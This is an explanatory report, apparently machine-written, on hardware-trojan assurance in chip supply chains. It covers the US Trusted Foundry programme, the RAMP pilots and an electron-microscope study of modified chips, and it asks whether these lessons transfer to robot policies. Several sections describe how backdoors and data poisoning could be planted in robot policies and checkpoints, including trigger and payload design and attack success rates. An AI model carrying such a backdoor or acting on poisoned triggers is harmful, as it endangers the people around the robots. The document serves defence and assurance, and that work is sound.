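# Hardware-trojan assurance for chips, and whether it transfers to robot policies trained on third-party data and checkpoints

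## Hidden triggers in chips and in robot policies

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture without the buyer's knowledge. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately put into a trained model that appears only under a particular condition. Both problems arise from relying on outside suppliers. Most chip design companies own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms. Robotics groups often start with models and recordings made by other people. Researchers have worked on the chip problem for well over a decade. Robot policies, the trained models that turn camera images, instructions and joint readings into robot movements, are much newer, so robotics may be able to borrow from the work on chips.

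### Trigger and payload

According to the standard taxonomy in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), every hardware trojan has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the rare condition that activates the trojan. The payload then makes the chip leak a secret, corrupt a result or stop working. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on tamper-evident chip wiring, describes a good trigger as one that keeps the payload hidden during testing but lets the attacker set it off easily later.

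An ordinary functional test feeds inputs to the chip and compares the outputs with the specification. If the trigger is one exact combination of $n$ input bits, there are $2^n$ combinations to test. For $n = 64$, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, which would take about 585 years at a billion per second. A trillion random tries would have about a one in 18 million chance of hitting the trigger. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper (Areno, 2020), calls exhaustive testing "statistically impossible in most cases".

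The odds are worse than this arithmetic suggests, because the attacker can choose a trigger that evades the tests. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, point out that production tests usually run at the foundry, so a malicious foundry can look at the test patterns and pick a condition that they never produce. Some triggers also require a sequence of inputs or a lapse of time. Production tests are designed to find accidental defects, such as a wire stuck at one value, rather than triggers chosen to escape them.

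It is unclear how often hardware trojans appear outside laboratories. Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers state in *Integrity at Every Link*, a roadmap for trustworthy hardware, that nobody has conclusively documented one in practice. They mention the best-known suspected case, a Syrian radar that gave no warning of an airstrike, purportedly because of trojans, but add that such stories are hard to confirm. Researchers have therefore learned about trojans mostly from examples they built themselves.

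### How a chip is made, and who could change it

The newest official list of ways to compromise custom chips is a threat catalogue from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dated 25 August 2026 in the agency's publication list, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. It has 18 categories, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026). The chip-technology firm Rambus, summarising the companion report on best practices, traces the threats from the design requirements to delivery, including the user documentation.

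Making a chip begins with those requirements, when customers, planners and engineers decide what the part must do. No circuit exists yet, and Areno assigns only one threat to this stage, the insider.

Designers then write the circuit in a hardware description language, and software translates this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Designers rarely write the whole circuit themselves, and get proven blocks, called intellectual property (IP), from outside vendors. The people who could plant a trojan include an employee, a block vendor, the maker of the design software, the author of a plug-in for that software and an intruder on the design network. An external design house may then turn the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Reimann and colleagues assume that such a firm has complete access to the design and works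 without oversight from the design's owner.

Before a chip design goes to the factory, engineers verify it by simulation and by mathematically comparing one version with another. Verification can itself be attacked, because someone who can edit the test plan can remove the part that would expose a trojan. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) covers this threat for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuit the buyer sets after manufacture by loading a file.

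The foundry converts the layout into masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer, and uses them to build chips on a silicon wafer. Foundry staff hold the entire layout and can still modify it. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) nevertheless rank the designer as a greater threat than the foundry in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They score the threat at 10 when the designer, the integrator (who joins the blocks together) and the foundry all conspire. The score falls to 8 without the foundry and to 6 without the designer. The scale is only a ranking. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a very rare trigger, while a foundry has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector is more likely to notice it.

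Packaging seals the cut-out chips in their housings. According to Rekhi and colleagues, no one can insert a trojan circuit after this step, but a component can still be swapped for another. Areno describes look-alike components that might be detected by their power draw once switched on, but that pass inspection if the only check is visual.

The next stage is testing. Nobody adds a circuit during testing, but Rekhi and colleagues call the stage critical because a corrupted test lets infected chips through. Areno lists falsified test results among the known attacks.

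Configuration, the last step before delivery, loads keys, identity numbers and settings onto the chip. A weak key or a wrong setting can leave an otherwise sound chip open to attack. The step matters far more on an FPGA because the configuration file contains the circuit design, and NSA lists swapping that file as a separate threat. Configuring an FPGA is the part of chip making most like downloading a trained model, because in both cases a file determines what generic hardware does. This comparison is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

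### How a robot policy is made, and who could change it

Many robot policies learn by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task, often with a second arm or a headset, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training adjusts the model until it responds to similar images with roughly the commands the person gave. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library, notes that with this method nobody has to write a formula for success, and the robot does less risky trial and error. The security problem is that the demonstrations take the place of a specification, so a policy that faithfully learns a malicious demonstration has learned correctly by the measure used in training.

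A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that starts from a model already trained on images and text. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The input $o_t$ is everything available at time $t$: the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. $A_t$ is a short run of future movements, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible run. One large function handles both seeing and deciding, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights.

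Kadam and Parsa describe the steps developers take to arrive at those weights. The list of who could interfere at each step is inferred from who handles which file.

The starting point is a vision-language model that a company or laboratory trained on web data. Its developer could alter it, and so could anyone able to place material on the web pages used to train it. Vassilev, of NIST, says in slides on attacks against generative AI that an attacker needs to corrupt only about 0.001% of the training data to induce failures. That would be ten demonstrations in a collection of a million, but the figure does not come from robots and may not apply to them.

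Many academic groups use Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million recorded demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot and 21 institutions. Pooling adds variety, which Kadam and Parsa report mattered more than quantity in tests of RT-1, an early robot policy. Hobbyists contribute demonstrations too. By September 2025, Cadene and colleagues had counted over 16,000 openly shared datasets in their library's format, from more than 2,200 contributors. Over half of the datasets were recorded on a family of arms that cost about €225 each. Anyone who contributes to, merges, converts or hosts a collection could add a doctored recording. Most industrial developers train mainly on their own data, so fewer outsiders could tamper with it, but an insider still could.

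Training on the pool produces a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights. The team that trained the model could have built in a hidden trigger, and anyone who controls the hosting account could replace the file. A buyer or researcher downloads the checkpoint and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations for their robot and task. Cadene and colleagues find that 50 demonstrations can be enough to train one small, popular kind of policy from scratch. With so few demonstrations, whoever records them, including a hired contractor, has a large influence on the policy.

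Once deployed, the policy may run entirely on the robot or partly on a remote server, whose operator could change the model after the buyer has finished testing. Some developers feed the robot's own attempts in service back into training, so the supply chain does not end at delivery as neatly as it does for most chips. The chip that runs the policy can also contain a trojan. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) found that a trojan in the circuit that executes a network could change the network's output for a chosen input without changing its weights, so checking the checkpoint file would not reveal it.

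### Backdoors, adversarial examples and ordinary flaws

A backdoored policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object on the table or a phrase in the instruction. "Trigger" and "payload" mean the same here as they do for chips, and some authors call the backdoor an AI trojan.

Clements and Lao classify attacks on neural networks by the phase in which they happen, and NIST (2025) likewise organises its terminology for attacks on machine learning partly by life-cycle stage. The phase distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example. With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the model before it goes into use. With an adversarial example, the attacker takes an untampered model $F$ and an ordinary input $x$, and searches for a nearly identical input $x^*$ for which $F(x^*) \neq F(x)$, although a person would judge the two inputs the same. Vetting suppliers may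 do a great deal against backdoors, but it does nothing against adversarial examples, because they don't depend on the supplier doing anything wrong.

An ordinary training flaw is harder to tell apart from a planted trigger. Kadam and Parsa cite evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, and that policies given long histories can come to rely on cues unrelated to the right action. Suppose a robot drops its load whenever a red mug is in view. Someone may have planted that behavior, or red mugs may just have appeared in the clumsier demonstrations. Reimann and colleagues separate a trojan from a random hardware fault by intent, and the same test applies here, but an engineer can't determine intent from a set of weights. The cause matters a lot when deciding whether to trust the supplier's next file, even if it may hardly matter for safety.

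Two rates describe how a backdoored policy performs. The clean success rate is how often it completes its task when no trigger is present, and the attack success rate is how often the hidden behaviour occurs when the trigger is present. Suppose a robot arm is meant to put a cup on a shelf. If it succeeds in 94 of 100 trials without the trigger and throws the cup in 88 of 100 further trials with the trigger in view, its clean success rate is 94% and its attack success rate is 88%. A policy without a backdoor might score 95% on the clean trials, and chance alone can easily produce a one-point gap between two runs of 100. A buyer whose tests never happen to include the trigger therefore could not reliably tell the two policies apart by their success rates.

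The attack success rate also needs a baseline. If the arm throws the cup in 2 of the 100 clean trials, the trigger plausibly explains nearly all of the 88. The trigger explains much less if a policy without the backdoor fumbles just as often whenever an unfamiliar object appears. The rate also depends on how the researcher defines a successful attack, and it will be higher if any failed task counts than if the arm must make a specific movement.

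The rarity argument also differs for robot policies. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, at eight bits per colour channel, has $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible values, so trying every input is even less feasible than on a chip. But a robot's trigger can be an everyday object that never appeared in the tests, and that object can appear in countless different images rather than one exact image.

### Three kinds of assurance

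Surveys of chip security, such as the one by Jain and colleagues, usually divide defences into detection and prevention. For a comparison with robots, it is more useful to ask what the buyer's confidence is based on.

Assurance can rest on the supplier. The buyer checks the supplier's people, premises and processes, or relies on an accreditation body to do so, and then accepts the product. Under NSA's guidance for FPGAs, however, a third party's statement that it has dealt with a threat is not enough, and the defence programme that uses the part has to verify this itself.

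Another way to gain confidence in a chip is to inspect it, most directly by comparing it with a golden reference, which is a design file or a chip known to be clean. Any unexplained difference is suspect, even if nobody can guess the trigger. However, *T-TER* describes what comes back from the foundry as "a literal black box", and taking a chip apart layer by layer to look inside destroys it. Someone who downloads a checkpoint can inspect every weight and make as many copies as needed, but has no golden reference to compare the weights with, because nobody designed them one by one and no design file specifies what they should be.

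The remaining option is to limit what an untrusted product can do. NSA accepts measures that leave the malicious function in place if they reduce the harm it can cause or stop the attacker from aiming and timing it. On a robot, a simple version would be a separate controller that caps the arm's speed and force, whatever the policy commands.

Chip buyers use all three, and the mix depends on the part and how serious its failure would be. Which of them still work when the product is a file of learned weights?

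## The US Trusted Foundry programme and the move to evidence from production data

The US Department of Defense has relied on vetted suppliers for its most sensitive custom chips since 2004. Since 2020, its officials have argued over whether records of how each chip was designed and made would be a better basis for trust. The department has also run trials with such records, so both approaches have a history to examine. A robot developer has much the same choice with a downloaded checkpoint, and can vet whoever trained it or ask for records of the training.

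### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

In October 2003 the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that made "trust" a minimum requirement for military chips. Interim guidance of 27 January 2004 then called for the most critical systems to use only trusted foundries for their custom chips, according to *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* by the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the Pentagon agency that accredits suppliers. The Pentagon and the NSA jointly ran the resulting Trusted Foundry programme. Its archived website gives 2004 as its first year. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), slides from a defence industry conference, gives 2003, the year of the strategy.

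The programme had to secure a supply of chips as well as prevent tampering. Governments account for only about 2% of world semiconductor demand, according to industry figures in the NDIA slides, and a military order may be for very few parts. A commercial factory has little reason to keep a production line open for such a customer, so the programme pooled orders from across the government and paid for guaranteed access.

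IBM ran the original trusted foundry, but in 2014 it agreed to hand over its chip business to GlobalFoundries. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, notes that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, and treats this as a sign of how unforgiving the industry's economics are. The Pentagon's main source of trusted chips had changed hands for commercial reasons. In October 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, called future access to trusted leading-edge chips uncertain. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) cites that warning and attributes the uncertainty to manufacturing costs, market trends and a supply chain that had spread around the world.

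GlobalFoundries continued the trusted work. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists its plant at Essex Junction, Vermont, as accredited to make masks, manufacture chips and process them afterwards. Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries* reports that DMEA later accredited the company's more advanced plant at Malta, New York. Coleman dates the accreditation of the company's 12-nanometre process to 31 March 2023. (The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips.) GlobalFoundries has since won a $3.13 billion contract under which DMEA can place orders for ten years.

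### What DMEA accredits and when the rule applies

DMEA defines "trusted" as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. A trusted source must keep an assured chain of custody, face no reasonable threat of supply disruption, prevent tampering, and protect the chip from reverse engineering. DMEA's Trusted Supplier Program covers design, mask making, manufacture, post-processing, packaging and testing. It also covers brokers, who arrange the work of several suppliers, and aggregators, who combine several customers' designs on one wafer.

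To qualify, a supplier needs security-cleared premises and staff, quality management, process controls, internal and external audits, and a written plan for the chain of custody, according to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024). To maintain the chain of custody, staff document each time someone acquires, transfers, handles or disposes of material, log the people involved, and watch the material directly. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year. All of these criteria concern how an organisation behaves and handles parts, so a supplier can meet them without anyone looking for a trojan in a particular chip.

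DoD Instruction 5200.44 requires the use of such a supplier. The department first issued it on 5 November 2012, according to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a progress report the Senate had requested. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). As DMEA quotes the rule, it applies when a chip is custom-designed, custom-made or tailored for a specific military use and will go into an "applicable system".

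The Inspector General's staff reported that, in the version of the instruction then in force, that term covered national security systems, systems where a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and other systems that a responsible official judged critical to military or intelligence missions. The instruction binds the department and its agencies, not their contractors. A programme office that wants a contractor to use accredited suppliers has to write that into the contract, according to the NDIA slides from 2023.

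The rule does not cover standard catalogue chips, which make up most military chips. The department orders custom chips only when nothing on the market has the function, performance or security it needs. Coleman adds that even some custom chips do not go through accredited suppliers, and that the great majority of the department's chip purchases bypass the trusted supply chain.

The programme had 83 accredited suppliers as of 6 September 2023, the latest date for which a total is available. They included 16 foundries and offered 193 accredited services. The programme's older archived website listed 49 suppliers. Auditors can visit 83 organisations, but they could hardly visit the 2,200 or more contributors of open robot data that Cadene and colleagues counted. Accreditation might still suit the few dozen companies and laboratories that release widely used checkpoints, though this is an inference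 from the numbers and nobody appears to have tried it.

### The argument over quantifiable assurance

In May 2020 the Pentagon's research director for modernisation said at an industry event that the trusted foundry model had failed. The department would instead adopt "zero trust", meaning it would assume nothing it bought was safe and validate everything before use.

Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that a modern factory needs specialists so rare that it has to recruit them worldwide, and that a plant that met the trusted foundry rules could not compete commercially. No state-of-the-art factory was accredited at the time, and the accredited ones were falling further behind. The officials also thought that the rules took too little account of programmable chips. If the sensitive functions are programmed onto a chip after manufacture, the foundry never has access to them,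 so there is less reason to insist on a cleared foundry.

The proposed replacement was "quantifiable assurance". A military programme would first analyse numerically the threats to its chip and the countermeasures available. It would then write a plan for applying those countermeasures and justify any remaining risk. Finally, the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of government laboratories that helps programmes check hardware and software, would independently review the analysis and the plan for completeness and correctness.

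Congress had already set deadlines in the defence act for the 2020 fiscal year, which required security standards for chip purchases by 1 January 2021 and required purchases from 1 January 2023 to meet them. The research office missed the first deadline. By October 2021 it had circulated two drafts of a standard for custom chips but still had to coordinate with other agencies and with industry. Officials blamed a late start, in July 2020, as well as the pandemic and staff turnover. In the 2022 budget, the President requested $509.2 million for the department's trusted microelectronics programme, including $243.2 million for secure design and quantifiable assurance.

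The research office had also wanted two organisations to lead the work. A naval laboratory at Crane, Indiana, was managing the prototype projects, and the NSA was to analyse the threats. In April 2021 the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate declined because the agency could not expand its capacity in time. That August the NSA sent a cost estimate for a supporting role. The inspectors recommended that the department either find the resources for the NSA's part or give the threat analysis to another organisation with the same expertise. This gap was more serious than the late paperwork, because a risk analysis depends on knowing what adversaries can do.

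The research office accepted the inspectors' recommendations in February 2022. Two months later the Deputy Under Secretary for research and engineering objected to parts of the report. He wrote in a memorandum that nobody could plan a transition to quantifiable assurance until the method had been shown to give the required protection, and that its effects on cost, schedule and performance were still unknown. He also accused the inspectors of mischaracterising how well the trusted foundry model worked.

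The inspectors replied that they had not judged the effectiveness of either approach, only described a transition that the research office had announced. In its documents, the office had written of replacing "outdated security protocols" and of an accreditation approach "which is being phased out", and the Deputy Under Secretary had supplied no documents that contradicted this. The inspectors have the stronger case on this narrow point. By February, however, the office was describing its aim differently. It said in its written response that quantifiable assurance was not meant to replace DMEA accreditation and that using an accredited supplier would count as one of the countermeasures.

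Congress took up the larger question of who has to prove what. In July 2022 a committee quoted the Deputy Under Secretary's demand for proof of protection "equal to or greater than" that of the trusted foundry. It worried that the department was setting an impossible standard, because any security model is hard to prove. The committee's objection is reasonable, since nobody had shown that the trusted foundry kept trojans out either. But the Deputy Under Secretary was right that the new method was unfinished, and its trials had barely begun. The committee ordered an independent review by the chief scientist of the Air Force.

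### Trusting people and trusting data

Victoria Coleman, who held that post, assembled 27 experts from government, defence contractors, chip companies and universities. They met four times in person, heard briefings that included classified material on threats, and published a consensus in August 2023. Several members worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, including Microsoft, Intel, Raytheon and IBM. Such a panel knows how factories work but is unlikely to conclude that commercial factories are the main danger.

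The panel's central distinction is between the trusted foundry, which relies on trust in people, and quantifiable assurance, which relies on trust in data. Coleman describes the trusted foundry mainly as a way to keep secrets. Cleared staff and controlled premises stop classified designs from reaching unauthorised people. But the trusted foundry "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice is enough to keep chips from being altered. The panel thinks it may be reasonable to assume that cleared employees have not sabotaged production, but that this is impossible to prove.

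The data approach uses measurements that factories already take. Chip makers track every batch of wafers closely because small variations ruin yields, and the same records can expose interference. The panel gives unexpected delays as one example. For example, if batches usually wait about four hours between two production steps and one waited thirty, an evaluator should ask why, because the delay may be innocent but it also gave someone time to tamper with the wafers. Other records can show whether the factory treated a military batch differently from neighbouring batches or made more chips than the customer ordered. Comparable checks during design cover how software places and connects the circuit's components, since some placement techniques make it harder to slip in extra circuitry.

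This approach works best in new factories. A highly automated plant already generates the records, and extra human guards would cost a lot and add little. An old plant without automation has few useful records and depends on its people regardless of policy. The approach also fails if a foundry refuses to share its records. A dishonest factory could also falsify them, a risk the panel's summary does not address.

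The panel rejected the word "quantifiable". It concluded that assurance "cannot be measured or quantified", although people can evaluate it using evidence and analysis. The original proposal called for a quantitative risk analysis, but the draft method had no figures for the likelihood or impact of different threats and treated them all as equally risky. The panel preferred an assurance case, a structured document that states a claim about a part, such as that nobody altered it during packaging, and sets out the argument, evidence and assumptions behind the claim. A reviewer can then challenge a particular assumption, which is difficult with a single score.

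Coleman calls the choice between security clearances and production data a false dichotomy. Production data cannot satisfy laws that restrict access to a design by nationality or clearance, and clearances do not reveal whether a chip has been altered. The panel proposed adding optional layers, which it called overlays, to ordinary commercial production. Nuclear weapons and office equipment would no longer have to follow the same rules, since a programme might need only a reputable supplier, or that supplier plus data checks, or data checks plus protection for export-controlled or classified designs.

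Estimates of the classified overlay's cost ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none of them credible without further analysis. It recommended reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety regulation. This means a buyer stops adding protection once the expense, time and trouble are grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. According to the panel, no known Pentagon programme has made chips under a policy of reducing risk regardless of cost.

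### Where the panel put the risk

The panel also rated each stage in the life of a custom chip, taking account of protections already available. It judged the consequences of a malicious alteration to be high at every stage, so the risk of alteration varies only with its likelihood. A rating of "Depends on programme" means that the military programme's decisions matter more than anything inherent in the stage.

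| Stage | Likelihood of alteration | Risk of alteration | Risk to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Depends on programme | Depends on programme | Depends on programme |
| Design | High | High | Depends on programme |
| Verification | Medium | Medium-high | Depends on programme |
| Mask fabrication | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium-high |
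| Testing of finished chips | High | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration and programming | High | High | Depends on programme |
| Integration into a system | Depends on programme | Depends on programme | Depends on programme |
| Operation and maintenance | Depends on programme | Depends on programme | Depends on programme |

The panel judged making masks and wafers to be the least risky part of the process. It thought that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change a chip or the manufacturing process at that stage without detection. Yet the department had concentrated its protection there and made minimal effort at the most vulnerable stages. The panel advised against prioritising further security for masks and wafers, and wanted the money to go to design, packaging, testing and configuration. The department also has far more influence over design than over a commercial factory,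 so money spent on design would probably achieve more.

Rekhi and colleagues reached a similar view, ranking the designer as a greater threat than the foundry. However, they ruled out new trojan circuits after packaging, while the panel rated packaging, testing and configuration as highly as design. This difference may arise because the panel counted any compromise of the part's integrity, including a wrong configuration as well as an added circuit. Both assessments are expert judgements made without a record of confirmed attacks to draw on.

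The low rating for wafer fabrication also has limits. The panel studied only digital custom chips made on advanced processes, finer than about 12 nanometres, in detail. Older plants, which make many military parts, have less automation and fewer measurements. The argument that interference would be noticed is most convincing when the adversary is a few employees of an honest company. It is weaker if the company's management or its government is behind the attack, because the people reading the measurements would then be working for the adversary.

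The criticism of past spending is also a little unfair to accreditation. When the panel wrote that the trusted foundry covers only fabrication, it was referring to the GlobalFoundries arrangement. DMEA also accredits designers, packaging firms and test houses. But relying on an accredited design house still means trusting its people, and Coleman argues that this leaves an integrity gap that data checks should fill.

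For robot policies, the table suggests looking at where an outsider could most easily change the result, rather than where security is most familiar. A secure data centre for the main training run is the closest equivalent to a guarded wafer plant, but it would not stop someone from contributing a doctored demonstration before the run or replacing the checkpoint afterwards. This is an analogy, and the panel did not rate any stage of machine learning.

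### The GPS chip and the RAMP pilots

The data approach arose from a problem with military satellite navigation. The Pentagon wanted small receivers for M-Code, an encrypted GPS signal that is harder to jam or fake. The receivers needed a custom chip made with a more advanced process than any accredited supplier offered. But Instruction 5200.44 required an accredited supplier, and the Pentagon refused the receiver programme's requests for an exemption.

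The programme's managers responded by analysing how other protections could make up for the missing accreditation. They took the analysis to JFAC, the Sandia national laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the department eventually approved it as a pilot. More than 80% of these protections overlapped with the basic level of the later draft guidance for quantifiable assurance. Export law was a separate obstacle. In August 2019 the State Department clarified that a chip falls outside the munitions rules until any defence-specific function has been programmed into it. The designers could therefore send a chip to a commercial foundry and load the sensitive functions afterwards. Getting access to the technology took more than two years.

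The contracts required the chip vendors to give JFAC all their design information, including the circuit description and the verification results. Coleman found that supplying these placed a fairly low burden on the developers. But the design databases arrived without critical blocks that the vendors had licensed from other companies, because of confidentiality agreements and limits on data rights. Government engineers therefore could not fully rebuild the design or verify it independently, and blocks from outside vendors are where they would want to look for a trojan.

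A robot developer would have the same difficulty. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded vision-language model can record its own demonstrations and training settings, but it cannot hand over the base model's original training data if it never received it. This comparison is an inference, though the licensing problem looks very similar. The robot team is better off in one respect, because it has the base model's weights, whereas JFAC did not have the missing blocks at all.

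The second trial was part of Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes, or RAMP, a Microsoft-led project to let defence companies design chips in a commercial cloud and make them in commercial factories. BAE Systems contributed a microprocessor for space and a mixed-signal chip, which handles both digital and analogue signals. Raytheon contributed a digital transceiver. Intel made two of the three chips and GlobalFoundries made the other. Design began in November 2021, the finished designs went to the factories in December 2022, and the wafers were complete by May 2023.

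The evaluators used version 3.0 of the draft standard for custom chips, at the first of its three levels of assurance. That version listed threats, the protections against each and the records that would demonstrate each protection. Both design teams and both foundries supplied what the government asked for. The companies were already creating all the required data in their normal work, except for country of origin. This is the strongest result in favour of the approach, because it means the evidence already exists and the extra work is in collecting, formatting and reading it.

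Those tasks proved harder than expected. Each company delivered a large volume of records in its own format, often compiled by hand. Reviewers generally looked at one protection or one type of record at a time, although the most useful clues may come from comparing different records. For example, a reviewer could spot an extra block by checking the list of licensed blocks that a designer verified against the blocks in the chip's floor plan, but making such comparisons by hand across a whole chip is very slow. The government also had too few people for the work, with the equivalent of about four full-time staff across RAMP and a related packaging programme.

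Licensing caused fewer gaps than in the GPS programme, but it still limited access. Some suppliers would release their blocks only to named individuals, and some makers of design software required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could see their tools' outputs, which verification depends on. The panel doubted that such arrangements could extend to many more programmes without a new approach to sharing.

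The panel says the pilot found inconsistencies, undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data. It gives no further details and does not report a trojan. It also does not report a trial in which engineers planted a trojan to test whether the records would reveal it, so there is no detection rate to compare with those from laboratory studies of finished chips. At the time of the review, the evaluators had nearly finished with the design data and were still working on the manufacturing data.

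RAMP's coverage also matched the panel's own table poorly. The pilot tested the data approach on design, where the panel saw great danger, and on wafer manufacture, where it saw little. The pilot left out packaging, which the panel rated as high-risk.

### The 2025 instruction and what has changed since

The panel found in 2023 that no standard for chip assurance existed, even though the date from which purchases were supposed to meet one had passed. The main policy since then is the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (DoD Instruction 5200.50), which took effect on 27 June 2025. It defines "evidence-based assurance" as justified confidence, reached through "a risk-informed, logical evaluation of evidence supported by data". It drops the earlier claim to measure assurance, which the panel had wanted removed.

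The instruction gives the armed services and defence agencies three ways to obtain chips, which they may combine. They can use a DMEA-accredited supplier, use evidence-based assurance, or have the head of the service or agency approve another risk-based method after considering the factors in Instruction 5200.44. Under a separate paragraph, they must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". Accreditation therefore remains the normal choice for a custom chip where a suitable supplier exists, but a programme that needs a more advanced process no longer has to fight for an exemption as the GPS managers did.

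The instruction also does not clearly separate trust in people from trust in data. Evidence-based assurance has to consider whether an accredited supplier was used, but the definition of an accredited supplier itself refers to evidence-based assurance of the supplier's people and processes. The other listed factors are the strategy for third-party design blocks, the chip's security features, the results of testing and verification, and measures against counterfeits. The inclusion of third-party blocks is welcome after the trouble in the pilots. Factory records like those RAMP collected are not on the list, although the wording allows for them, and the instruction sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. The NSA's August 2026 catalogue of threats to custom chips partly fills that gap by giving programmes a common list of what the evidence should address.

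Intel completed its defence prototype programme in 2026, which should make it easier for military designers to use an advanced American factory. But a prototype programme is not an accreditation, and a buyer who uses any unaccredited factory must still justify the choice by one of the other routes. DMEA has accredited IBM, which left chip manufacturing in the deal with GlobalFoundries, to provide security services inside another company's advanced American chip business. This resembles the overlay that the panel recommended, in which vetted people are added to a commercial operation.

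In 2026 the quantum-computing company IonQ bought SkyWater, an American foundry with a long record of defence work. SkyWater's Minnesota plant first gained DMEA's highest category of accreditation in 2010 and had to be accredited again when SkyWater started up in 2017, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*. Its Florida packaging operation gained the same status later. A new owner can change the managers, staff and procedures on which an accreditation depends, so the sale gives DMEA a reason to review SkyWater's. Production records for chips made before the sale would remain just as informative, provided that someone outside the company had kept a copy.

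## Comparing a finished chip with its design: the four-chip imaging study

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study that Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023, measured how often physical inspection finds changes to a chip. The researchers imaged four real chips with an electron microscope, compared them with their design files, and found 37 of 40 planted differences. The RAMP pilot produced no equivalent figure for how often factory records would expose a trojan.

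An inspector who compares images of a chip with its design file does not have to guess the trojan's trigger. But the study covers only part of the supply chain, because Puschner and colleagues assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house and that any tampering happens during manufacture or transport.

### How the two teams set up the test

A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, small circuits that each perform a simple function, such as NAND or NOR. Designers take them from a library made for a particular manufacturing process, and software arranges them in rows. Filler cells, which compute nothing, occupy the gaps.

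Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed the four chips as part of a doctorate and had them manufactured. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the team could not build trojans into finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. This is a fair substitute because the inspector sees the same mismatch whether someone changed the chip or the file.

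The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. According to the record for the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten involved filler cells and imitated an attacker who adds logic in an empty space, and the other six replaced one working cell with another of the same size. The four chips had 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000. The blue team had to find them without knowing where they were or exactly what to look for.

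The test measured whether inspectors can notice a single wrong cell. None of the 40 changes was a working trojan, and a real trojan might need several changed cells.

### From a chip to a list of suspect cells

The cells sit at the bottom of a chip, under a stack of wiring layers. The blue team exposed them from the back so that it didn't have to strip off the wiring layer by layer. It first milled away silicon with a computer-controlled machine, then etched away more with choline hydroxide.

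The team then photographed the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across the sample and builds an image from the electrons that come back. Each image covers only a tiny area, so the team took thousands, each overlapping its neighbours by 10%, and stitched them together with software. The picture of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 images.

Next, Puschner and colleagues lined up the picture with the design file, which gives the position and type of every cell. An image taken from the back is a mirror image, so they flipped and rotated the coordinates. Stitching errors had also distorted the picture into a slight trapezoid. Scaling, shifting and rotating could not correct this, so they also applied a perspective transformation. The software could then cut out a small picture of each cell in the file.

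The software then ran two checks. Where the file listed a filler cell, it looked for vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. Working cells contain vias, so a dot in a supposed filler cell suggested added logic. For working cells, the software used template matching. It compared all cells with the same label against a reference image of one of them, so a NOR cell labelled as NAND should stand out. Some cell types look too similar for this to work, so for those the software compared only the pattern of vias.

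The reference pictures came from the chip under inspection, so the team did not need a second chip known to be clean. The design file served as the golden reference.

### Detections, misses and false alarms

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
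| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
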